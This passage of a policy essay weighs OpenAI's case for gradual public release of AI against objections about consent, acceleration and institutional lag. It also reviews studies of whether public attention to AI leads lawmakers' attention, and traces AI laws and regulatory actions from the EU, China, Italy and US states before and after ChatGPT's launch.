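OpenAI has conceded part of this. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* warned workers and policymakers not to focus too much on what current systems could do. Two years later, OpenAI called safety lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In November 2025, it described the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense". That gap weakens the argument most, because people learn from hands-on use only about the abilities they try.

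Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a related objection in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He supports iterative deployment for now but expects phase changes, when precautions that used to work fail or no longer match the threat. Plausible past examples include GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1. If more such changes are coming, a run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, and a developer has to use each release partly to work out when to stop.

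### How low the early stakes are

The harm from an early mistake depends on how many people the system reaches and whether the developer can withdraw it. GPT-2 seems to have done little harm, and OpenAI can switch ChatGPT off because it runs on the company's own servers. But releasing even a weak model to a billion users is a large experiment. OpenAI uses social media as a warning. Its *Intelligence as a Utility* argues that developers should build protections before AI becomes fully embedded in everyday life, which is the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma.

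OpenAI allowed for the stakes to rise. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the downsides of release, such as helping malicious actors or "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits. It didn't explain how anyone would know when that had happened.

### Whether release shortens the time

Early release can get institutions started sooner while also bringing forward the thing they are preparing for. Its net effect is

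change in preparation time = (months sooner that institutions start) − (months sooner that the capability arrives)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would start preparing for AI-assisted hacking 12 months before models became good at it. The early release of a popular chatbot makes the government start ten months sooner. If the money the chatbot attracts also makes models good at hacking six months sooner, the government has 16 months to prepare. If it makes them good at hacking 14 months sooner, the government has only eight months and would have been better off without the early release.

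Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the launch might affect "acceleration risk", its term for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would quieter publicity. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work, and launched in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so nobody can use them to calculate the net effect of early release. OpenAI also expected GPT-4 to increase demand for competing products in other countries.

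According to Mowshowitz, ChatGPT mattered mainly as a "starting gun" for spending on AI and as a source of money and attention for OpenAI. Total corporate investment in AI, which covers far more than language models, began to recover only in 2024. By 2026 OpenAI was describing a "flywheel" in which wide access brings in business, the business pays for computing power and research, and these produce more capable AI. OpenAI presents this as a benefit of wide access, but it also explains how public use makes the next system arrive sooner. Competitors can also train their own models on a released model's outputs, a technique known as distillation.

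A defender of early release can reply that the race would have happened anyway. Students copied GPT-2 within months, and if a competitor was about to release a good chatbot in 2022, OpenAI can't have changed the dates of later releases by much. This is reasonable, but it reduces the benefit of early release as well as the harm, since the public would soon have had the competitor's chatbot to learn from.

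### Slow adoption as a source of time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, also think that society will have time to adapt, but for a different reason. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. Laboratories may invent things quickly, but most effects on the economy come only after organisations change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much benefit from electricity, because their owners had to redesign them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, a share that is presumably higher now.

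Adoption is slower still where errors are dangerous. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict it. Hospitals that learn from such failures will be slow to trust the next tool.

If this is right, a hospital that takes ten years to adopt a diagnostic model also gives its regulator ten years to adapt, whatever OpenAI does with its chatbot. Society would then not need release in steps to gain time, at least for the most consequential uses. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour wide access, but mainly because it spreads power and gives defenders the same tools as attackers.

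Narayanan and Kapoor accept that slow adoption may not give society enough time to adapt. They call the slow pace of regulation a problem even if AI spreads no faster than it does now, and they say very rapid adoption could leave regulators unable to intervene until it was too late. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

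Misuse is the bigger difficulty for this argument. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, while the hospital under attack is still waiting for next year's budget. The paper also argues that restricting the best models delays wide access to similar ones by a few months at most.

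Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Governments could, for example, screen orders for synthetic DNA or pay security researchers to find flaws in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. This approach works only if institutions use the time they have, and in May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan called the American government's record on resilience "underwhelming". They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate about AI risk support. State legislatures had been more active, passing dozens of the roughly 700 AI bills before them in 2024.

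Developers also affect how institutions use the time that early release gives them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits of frontier models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. According to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*, OpenAI lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did, and the company later made its own proposals for auditing and incident reporting. A sympathetic explanation is that OpenAI thought a state was the wrong body to make such rules. Even so, the legislature had responded within two years of ChatGPT's launch, and OpenAI helped to stop the bill even though its argument for early release relies on such responses.

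### Consent

Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objects to gradual release itself in *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023). Mizrahi imagines a drug company that admits its drug has safety problems and proposes to deal with them by selling the drug gradually, so that people can get a feel for the stronger drugs to come. Nobody would take this proposal seriously. A drug company has to test its product on volunteers who have given informed consent, and show that it is safe and effective, before selling it to the public. Mizrahi wants AI companies to do the same.

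OpenAI does test its models before release, and more than 50 outside experts examined GPT-4. A trial with volunteers also couldn't show what happens to homework when every pupil in a country has a chatbot, because the effect appears only at scale. But this defence makes the consent problem worse. Unlike a patient, who can refuse a trial drug, a man who loses his savings to a cloned voice never agreed to take part and couldn't have opted out. Researchers go on studying drugs after they reach the market, as Mizrahi acknowledges, but by then a regulator has approved them. The objection holds even if society learns a great deal from early release, because a private company still decides when the experiment begins.

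### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI has gradually asked more of governments. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of policy, proposed in *To get AI right, it should be a right* that society treat access to AI as a right and consider the social effects of AI earlier than it did those of railways or the internet. That November OpenAI still wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on almost all uses of current systems. It thought ordinary regulation might not do much if superintelligence came at unprecedented speed. In both cases it wanted a "resilience ecosystem" for AI, modelled on the standards, monitoring and emergency teams that grew up around internet security.

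By June 2026, OpenAI was asking for specific government measures, which goes well beyond expecting society to adapt because people have access to chatbots. Its public policy agenda lists resilience as one of five principles. In it, the company supports frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and asks Congress for a federal framework that would preempt state laws on the same risks once it exists. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, calls for a government-wide resilience plan and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for frontier AI safety.

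OpenAI also became less committed to general release. In its cybersecurity action plan, it rejects both releasing the most advanced cyber capabilities without restriction and confining them to a few organisations. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each restricted access to some models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the need for AI defences against other AI must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 7 September 2026).

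Two days later Lehane published *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Lehane warned that the window was closing and that governments had limited time to set up safeguards "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". Lehane urged Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane also endorsed four California bills on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, young people's use of companion chatbots, and the screening of orders for synthetic genes. OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and Lehane said it had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities".

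This explanation is a problem for the original argument. The public had been using ChatGPT for almost four years, and OpenAI had better information than anyone about how. Yet OpenAI changed its mind because of what its newest models could do, including early signs that AI was speeding up AI research, which hardly anyone would discover through everyday use of a chatbot. If experience of earlier systems prepared people well for later ones, the company with the most experience should have had less to reconsider. The word "jump" also fits poorly with the continuous progress that OpenAI assumed in 2025, although rapid, continuous progress can look like a jump to people who see it only at each release.

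The endorsements may be weaker evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than Lehane suggests. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and the duties in the gene-synthesis bill fall on other companies. The timing also shows that California's lawmakers acted on these problems before OpenAI endorsed the bills. The post doesn't refute the claim that early release helps, because institutions might have been even further behind if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT to the public.

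The possibility that institutions may fall behind even after four years of mass use counts heavily against the idea that early release is enough. A developer can't assume that institutions will use the time to adapt, and would have to check before releasing the next system. OpenAI has taken some steps in this direction. In 2026 it paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. Lehane also accepts that development should slow or stop when OpenAI can't make a system safe enough. But that condition concerns the company's own safeguards, so it would allow a release even if Congress had passed nothing and the hospitals hadn't yet fixed their networks.

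## Studies of whether public attention leads lawmakers' attention

Early release can prompt institutions to prepare only if officials notice what the public has noticed. Political scientists have tried to test this by counting what lawmakers, the public and journalists write or say about a subject each day or week, and seeing whose count changes first. These counts measure attention, the first stage of a response, so they can't show whether a bill followed.

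### Vector autoregression

A simple correlation between the public's messages about AI and those of lawmakers isn't much use, because interest in AI grew almost everywhere during the 2010s and any two growing series will be correlated. Vector autoregression is a stricter test. It lets a researcher check whether last week's public attention helps predict this week's attention in Congress, once the prediction already takes account of Congress's own past. With three groups and two weeks of history, the equation for Congress is

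*C*ₜ = *a* + *b*₁*C*ₜ₋₁ + *b*₂*C*ₜ₋₂ + *c*₁*P*ₜ₋₁ + *c*₂*P*ₜ₋₂ + *d*₁*N*ₜ₋₁ + *d*₂*N*ₜ₋₂ + *e*ₜ

*C*ₜ is the number of messages about AI from Congress in week *t*, *P* is the number from the public, and *N* is the number of news articles. The subscripts *t*−1 and *t*−2 mean one and two weeks earlier. The constant is *a*, and *e*ₜ is the part of Congress's attention that the model does not predict. The *b* terms measure how much Congress's own past attention predicts its current attention, the *c* terms measure how much the public's past messages add to that prediction, and the *d* terms measure how much past news adds. The researcher writes similar equations for *P* and *N* and estimates all three.

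Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c*₁ is 0.0001, *b*₁ is 0.5 and the other *b*, *c* and *d* terms are zero. If the public posts 10,000 more tweets about AI than usual in one week, the model predicts one extra tweet from Congress the next week, half a tweet the week after, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. Researchers call this running total a cumulative impulse response and usually report it instead of the separate coefficients.

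If the *c* terms are clearly different from zero, economists say that public attention "Granger-causes" congressional attention. The name is misleading, because the test shows only that one series helps to predict the other. Suppose a company demonstrates a new system on a Friday. Enthusiasts tweet about it over the weekend, while congressional offices wait for a staff meeting and post the following week. Public attention would then predict congressional attention even if nobody in Congress had read a public tweet. A hearing announced a month ahead could also prompt public discussion before it took place, so the effect would come before its cause. A researcher can add news coverage to the model, as in the equation above, but can't add every possible common cause. An experiment avoids this problem, for example by emailing some legislators about AI and others about something else.

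### AI on Twitter from 2017 to 2019

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the most direct test for AI. Schiff collected 4,895,518 tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence, all from January 2017 to December 2019. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Of the 612 members who tweeted, 291 tweeted about AI, and about one in 750 of their tweets concerned it.

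Schiff also used keyword lists to sort the messages by frame, the aspect of AI each one emphasised. Words such as "bias" and "privacy" marked the ethics frame, "invest" and "growth" the innovation frame, and "China" and "arms race" the competition frame. A message could fit several frames or none. About 19% of the public's tweets used the innovation frame and 5% used the ethics frame, while each of these frames appeared in 28% of the messages from Congress.

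Schiff's main estimates come from a model that is simpler than vector autoregression and relates one group's messages to another's in the same week. The table shows how much a group's messages changed, relative to its weekly average, when another group's attention was one standard deviation higher, a fairly typical fluctuation. An asterisk marks results that would arise less than 5% of the time if there were no real relationship.

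| Predictor | Outcome | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Congress | +22.4%* | +20.2%* | +13.1% | +3.7% |
| New York Times | Congress | +13.1%* | +18.0%* | +13.6% | +3.7% |
| Congress | Public | +2.4%* | +1.7%* | +2.8% | +1.4% |
| Congress | New York Times | +8.5%* | +9.0%* | +6.1% | +1.2% |
| New York Times | Public | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.9% | −0.9% |
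| Public | New York Times | +0.9% | +6.7% | +3.3% | −2.0% |

Schiff concluded that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethics or to competition with other countries. The overall effect, a 22.4% increase, amounts to about one and a half extra AI tweets a week from all of Congress. That percentage may be somewhat too high. Schiff gives Congress's average as 6.66 AI tweets a week, but 1,477 tweets over the study's 157 weeks would be 9.4 a week, which would make the increase about 16%.

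The table looks like strong evidence that influence runs from the public to Congress, since 22.4% is so much larger than 2.4%. But in a regression of this kind, the percentage is roughly

effect of *x* on *y*, in percent ≈ 100 × *r* × (standard deviation of *y* ÷ average of *y*)

where *r* is the correlation between the two series, which is the same whichever one the researcher treats as the cause. Congress posted so few tweets about AI that its weekly count varied a great deal relative to its average. The public posted about 31,000 a week, and that number was much steadier. This alone could produce the difference between the two percentages. The statistical evidence is about equally strong in both directions, with p-values of 0.003 and 0.002. So the same-week figures show that the two groups tended to talk about AI at the same time, and say almost nothing about who started.

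Schiff's vector autoregression is better evidence on direction because it uses data from earlier weeks. In that model, the public's messages accounted for 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention and the New York Times for another 4% to 5%, while the other groups accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the public's. But when Schiff ran the simpler model using only messages from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects on Congress were statistically insignificant and shrank as the delay grew. If the public did lead Congress, it probably did so within a few days, and weekly counts are too coarse to show that clearly. Schiff counted by the week partly because Congress posted too few AI tweets to count by the day.

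The link was stronger among the 42 members who tweeted about AI at least ten times. One would expect this if public attention mainly encourages lawmakers who are already interested, as Kingdon thought personal experience does. But Schiff attributes 5.45 extra tweets a week to those 42 members and only 1.10 to all of Congress. Both figures could be right only if the other members tweeted less about AI when the public tweeted more, which seems unlikely.

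The result on ethics is also uncertain. The estimated effect was 0.26 tweets a week for ethics and 0.46 for innovation, each with a margin of error of nearly 0.4 tweets either way. The difference of 0.2 could easily be chance, so the data don't show that Congress was more responsive to the public on innovation than on ethics. Schiff's keywords also missed 30% of the public's ethics tweets in a hand-checked sample, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

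The share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half over the three years, while the share among the public rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%. Something other than the #AI public was making members of Congress interested in the ethics of AI. News coverage may have done so, since the share of New York Times articles on AI that touched on ethics rose from around 70% to more than 90%. Researchers and campaigning organisations may also have played a part.

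All of this happened between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside the industry could have used a capable general-purpose chatbot. The people who tweeted with the hashtag #AI were mostly reacting to things they had read or worked on. Public and congressional attention to AI therefore rose and fell together without mass hands-on use of such tools. Hands-on use may have strengthened the connection since then, and Schiff mentions greater public familiarity with AI as one way the results might change.

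### Which members of the public lawmakers follow

People who tweet about AI are not typical voters. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) distinguished between several kinds of public in *Who Leads?*, a study of the 2013–2014 Congress. They used software to find recurring topics in 651,116 tweets by members of Congress and kept 46 political issues, which included gun violence, the minimum wage and surveillance by the National Security Agency, but not AI. They then measured how much attention the same issues received from 36 large media outlets and four samples of Twitter users: 10,000 supporters of each party, 10,000 people who followed a major news outlet, and 25,000 randomly chosen US users.

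Their vector autoregression used the daily share of attention each group gave an issue over the previous seven days. Daily data make it easier to see which group changed its attention first. The table shows the predicted response in Congress when a group raised an issue's share of its attention by ten percentage points. The responses are totals over 15 days, so a total of 3 points means an average of 0.2 points a day.

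| Group whose attention rises | Democrats in Congress, one-day rise | Democrats in Congress, permanent rise | Republicans in Congress, one-day rise | Republicans in Congress, permanent rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party's supporters | about 3 | about 7 | about 3 | about 7 |
| People who follow the news | 2.25 | 5.75 | 1.75 | 4.25 |
| Random users | 2 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Barberá and colleagues concluded that members of Congress are more likely to follow the public than to lead it, and that they mainly follow their own supporters. Random users' attention also had some predictive power, slightly more in the election year of 2014, so Schiff is a little too absolute in citing the study as finding that the general public does not lead Congress. But the general public paid so little attention to politics that a ten-point rise in its attention to any issue would be very unusual. Members of Congress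 shifted their attention by large amounts more often, which gave them more chances to lead even though each shift had less effect.

Shifts in media attention predicted later shifts among politicians and the public more strongly than the reverse, and the media were most likely to follow the interests of party supporters. So when lawmakers seem to respond to voters, they may sometimes be responding to journalists who write for those voters. Barberá and colleagues included media attention in their model, but they call their analysis descriptive and accept that it can't rule out unobserved causes.

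If these results carry over to AI, the number of chatbot users may matter less to Congress than who they are and whether they talk about AI as a political issue. The half of American adults who use chatbots resemble the general public much more than a party's core supporters. Mass use would have a large effect in this way only if it made many people politically interested in AI or gave party activists a reason to take up the issue. The people using the #AI hashtag in Schiff's study resemble the attentive group. Schiff expects them to be younger, better educated and more often male than other Americans, and notes that such people are more likely to contact their representatives.

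Surveys, like Twitter, provide evidence that lawmakers follow public priorities. Bernardi, Bischof and Wouters (2020) compared surveys, protests and legislative agendas in four Western democracies over almost 40 years, and found that the public priorities recorded in surveys affected what legislatures worked on, while protests rarely did. In countries with strong parties, though, the parties may lead the public instead. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier Swedish study's finding that voters followed the parties' opinions on computers and robots in the 1980s and 1990s. That would make an American result a poor guide to Sweden even if nothing had changed since 2014.

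### Attention before and after the launch of ChatGPT

Several studies compare what people wrote or said about AI before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the clearest numbers are for news. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from six months before the launch to six months after. The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. The abstract describes a tenfold increase, but these averages show a 6.4-fold increase.

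Even 6.4 could be too high. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch, though Fox News seems unlikely to have published almost nothing about AI in the second half of 2022. Still, coverage rose at every kind of outlet and roughly tripled at BuzzFeed, so there was surely a large increase.

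Some of the extra coverage wasn't about ChatGPT. On most of the sites, between a quarter and a half of the later articles didn't mention it, which would be roughly 200 to 400 articles a month, more than the total before the launch. ChatGPT may have made reporters more interested in AI generally, or they may have been covering other events in the same months. In March 2023, for instance, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models, which could have influenced politicians who had never used a chatbot.

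The share of articles with language about danger also rose, from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two readers separately judged 400 sentences that contained such language, and both found that the share presenting AI itself as the source of danger rose from about a third to about two thirds. Much of the change came from worries about specific uses that people could now try for themselves, such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague references to the risks of AI also roughly doubled.

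*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million people between its launch and 1 February 2023. About a fifth of these people had tweeted about it within 12 days of the launch. The volume of tweets then fell until the new year and rose again in January, after news of Microsoft's interest in OpenAI and of a paid version of ChatGPT. The January rise fits a reaction to business news better than a reaction to first using the tool, although new users were presumably arriving throughout.

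The tone became more critical over the two months. People in programming jobs tended to join early, while people in writing-heavy jobs joined later and were less positive. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that the discussion soured because more sceptical people entered it, not because early enthusiasts changed their minds. They have good evidence that the newcomers were more sceptical, but it is less certain that the early enthusiasts kept their views. The study compared each person's average attitude with the date of their first tweet, and an average can't show whether someone's view changed.

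If the study is right about who joined when, officials who listened to the public in the first week heard mainly from technically minded people, and those who listened in January heard from more of the people who thought ChatGPT might replace them. Wider exposure could then change both which problems lawmakers hear about and how soon. However, the study did not measure whether lawmakers were listening.

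Bruinsma and colleagues searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 articles that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, people from companies 15, politicians 14 and people from non-governmental organisations 10. People from companies and universities wrote the other four together. The number of articles rose noticeably from January 2023, and those about short-term risks such as bias and job losses increased the most. No politician wrote an article about long-term risks such as human extinction.

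Bruinsma and colleagues take this as evidence that academics rather than politicians led the Swedish debate. Academics were the most visible group, but counting authors doesn't show that anyone followed them. Editors choose which articles to print and may prefer professors on a technical subject, and politicians can speak in parliament instead. The study also offers little evidence about the wider public, who seldom get to write opinion pieces in national newspapers. It does suggest that some of the pressure on officials after the launch came from experts who had known about language models for years and now had an audience.

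Parliamentary speeches are the best evidence of lawmakers' own attention. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) examined debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because members talked more about ethics and regulation. American members emphasised defence, Singaporean members economic innovation and worker training, and members of the European Parliament ethical governance. Swiss members said relatively little, mostly about regulation.

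An election or scandal in one legislature can't easily explain a rise in four such different ones. A worldwide cause is much more likely, and the launch of ChatGPT is the obvious candidate. But the European Parliament was also working on the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, so its members would have talked a lot about AI regulation in 2023 and 2024 anyway. The timing is therefore better evidence of ChatGPT's influence in the other three legislatures.

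Lawmakers' emphasis on ethics and regulation contrasts with Schiff's finding that the public led Congress only on economic matters. The public may have become more influential on ethics once millions of people had tried a chatbot. Lawmakers may also have been continuing a shift towards ethics that had begun in Congress by 2019, now prompted by many more newspaper articles. Suter and colleagues measured what lawmakers said but not what the public had said beforehand, so their results fit either explanation.

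Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1,514,950 speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026. Attention to AI rose over the period, as did the share of speeches about AI and work, although that share was still below 1% in 2026. More than three years of growth is some evidence against a single short peak of the kind Downs described. However, the growth can't all be a delayed reaction to one product from 2022, because newer models and rising investment also gave lawmakers reasons to mention AI.

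More attention also didn't necessarily mean more interest in restricting AI, so a speech about AI isn't always a step towards regulating it. Of the responses to AI's effects on work that members of these parliaments proposed, 55.2% involved promoting AI through investment or support for its adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training and 2.3% compensating workers. Chueri and Törnberg found that governing parties leaned more towards promotion and opposition parties more towards regulation. These figures cover only speeches about work, so they don't contradict the emphasis on regulation that Suter and colleagues found in debates about AI as a whole.

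### Hands-on use and press coverage

The launch of ChatGPT almost certainly increased attention to AI among journalists, lawmakers and the public, but none of these studies shows how much of the increase came from using the tool rather than reading about it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues come closest, since they emphasise that ChatGPT let people form opinions from first-hand use. However, they treat a person's first tweet about ChatGPT as the moment of adoption, and people can tweet about it without having used it.

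A researcher could try to separate the effects of use and news coverage by adding the number of users, *U*, to the vector autoregression. If last week's use predicted this week's attention in Congress after accounting for last week's news, that would be at least a hint that use has its own effect. But use and coverage both rose sharply in late 2022, so the model could hardly separate their effects in that period. Use later grew more smoothly, which causes a different problem.

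Analysts commonly replace each series with its week-to-week changes, as Schiff did, so that two rising trends don't look related by accident. But if a chatbot gained exactly five million users every week, the series of changes would be constant and couldn't help predict lawmakers' attention. The model would therefore miss the effect if steady growth in use slowly made lawmakers more interested in AI. A null result would be weak evidence against an effect of hands-on use, and the existing positive results are also weak evidence for one.

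Comparing places would help more than longer national series. With weekly counts of chatbot users and local news stories about AI for each American state, a researcher could check whether legislators talked about AI sooner where use had grown faster but coverage had not. OpenAI presumably has the user counts for its own product. Sudden losses of access might also be useful, because use would stop while news coverage continued, but most outages are too short for any legislature to notice, and a ban on a popular chatbot would itself be big news.

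## Laws and official actions before and after ChatGPT

Dated laws, orders and regulations can show how far institutions went beyond talking about AI. Officials may have started work on an action years before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, even if it came soon after the launch and looks like a reaction to it. The table counts months from the launch, rounded to the nearest month, and lists any earlier work in a separate column.

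### The main actions in order

| Month | Date | Action | Work begun before the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −19 | April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | A policy paper of February 2020 |
| 4 | 30 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data through ChatGPT | EU data protection law, which has applied since 2018 |
| 9 | 15 August 2023 | China's measures on generative AI take effect | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2021) and on synthetic content (2022) |
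| 11 | 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs an executive order on AI | A non-binding "AI Bill of Rights" of October 2022 |
| 11 | 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit | None of this kind |
| 20 | 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with a new chapter on general-purpose models | The 2021 proposal |
| 26 | 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Not applicable |
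| 32 | 2 August 2025 | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models start to apply | Draft articles from 2021 and 2022 |
| 34 | 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, on the safety of frontier models | None |
| 37 | December 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act, on the same subject | None |
| 44 | 27 July 2026 | The EU postpones the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems | Those rules were in the 2021 proposal |

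Most of what governments did in the first year after ChatGPT's launch built on something already in place. The Bletchley summit was an exception, but it created no binding obligations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which had no such basis, were enacted about three years after the launch. Both require developers of frontier models to adopt safety frameworks, assess critical risks and report serious incidents, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). California could have acted a year earlier, but Governor Newsom vetoed a previous bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly twelve months later.

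Italy's order is the clearest case here of public use leading to official action. On 20 March 2023, a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Italy's data protection authority issued its order ten days later. Liguori and Foco (2023) write in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* that it opened its investigation after this breach and months of heavy press coverage. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and didn't check users' ages. Both the breach and the concern about users' ages arose because the public was using ChatGPT.

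The Italian authority could move this fast because it was enforcing an existing law, but its actions didn't last. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April. The authority announced a €15 million fine in December 2024, and the Court of Rome annulled it on 18 March 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) records. The court ruled that Italy lacked jurisdiction over OpenAI, without finding that the company had obeyed the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up European enforcement against generative AI as one fine and "zero survivors".

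Biden's order also came quickly, and it lasted less than 15 months. It required developers of advanced models to report to the government and asked for guidance on marking AI-generated content. ChatGPT's weekly users doubled during the order's first ten months, so if wider use makes governments regulate more, the effect was too weak to keep the order in force after a change of president. Safety institutes spread more widely. The American and British governments set theirs up around the time of the Bletchley summit, and at a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, several other countries and the EU promised their own.

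### Two responses stage by stage

China's measures and the EU's rules on general-purpose models cover the kind of system behind ChatGPT. It is hard to say exactly when officials first paid attention, so the first row below combines the wait for attention with the wait for a proposal. For the EU, the proposal is the European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023, which wrote duties for these models into the AI Act.

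| Interval, in days | China's generative AI measures | EU rules on general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT to proposal | 132 | 196 |
| Proposal to enactment | 90 | 394 |
| Enactment to application | 36 | 386 |
| Total | 258 | 976 |

The EU took 718 days longer than China, and 654 of those extra days came after the proposal. Both drafted a response to the new chatbots within about half a year. Procedure accounts for nearly all of the difference, as legal scholars who write about the pacing problem would expect.

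China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures for generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative measures for generative artificial intelligence services including design requirement*. The translated text of its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows that the agency approved the measures on 23 May, 13 days after comments closed. Six other agencies also signed them, and no parliamentary vote was required. The agencies still took objections into account. Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) found that the final version toned down several duties in the draft and gave development the same weight as security.

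In the EU, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both had to agree on the AI Act. Member states had been drafting articles on general-purpose AI since 2021, and the Council adopted a position that included them on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch. That position left the detailed duties to a later decision by the Commission. The subject was therefore on the EU's agenda before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT probably explains why the final act has a whole chapter on it. Without ChatGPT, the EU might have had weaker rules on these models, or similar ones a year or two later. That is a guess, but even two years is shorter than the 32 months estimated by treating the whole response as a reaction to the launch.

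The AI Act also allows a comparison within a single law. Its rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, were in the Commission's original proposal and predate ChatGPT. According to the implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after that proposal. The chapter on general-purpose models took 26 months from its proposal to its application.

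This looks like a large effect of public exposure, but the chapter had two other advantages. Lawmakers added it to a bill that was already halfway through the legislature, and having such a bill available matters in Kingdon's theory. The chapter also didn't depend on technical standards, because the Commission let developers rely on a code of practice instead.

The high-risk rules did wait for standards. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still writing the rest. Wider use of chatbots is unlikely to help a committee finish a standard for medical or hiring software sooner.

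On 19 November 2025, the European Commission therefore proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules would have started to apply, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the final approval to 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline gives 29 May, which is probably an error. Rules for listed uses now apply 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI inside regulated products such as machinery apply in August 2028, a year later than planned.

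The postponement took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force, while the original act took 39 months. European procedure is evidently more flexible than the original act's record suggests, at least when a deadline is close and the change reduces what firms have to do. The same amending law added a ban on AI tools that make non-consensual sexual images, which applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. However, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gave itself more time.

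### Counts of hearings, bills and laws

A few famous laws could be unrepresentative, so researchers also count all laws and official actions that mention AI. Most of the figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and the 2026 edition. A dash means neither edition gives a number in its text.

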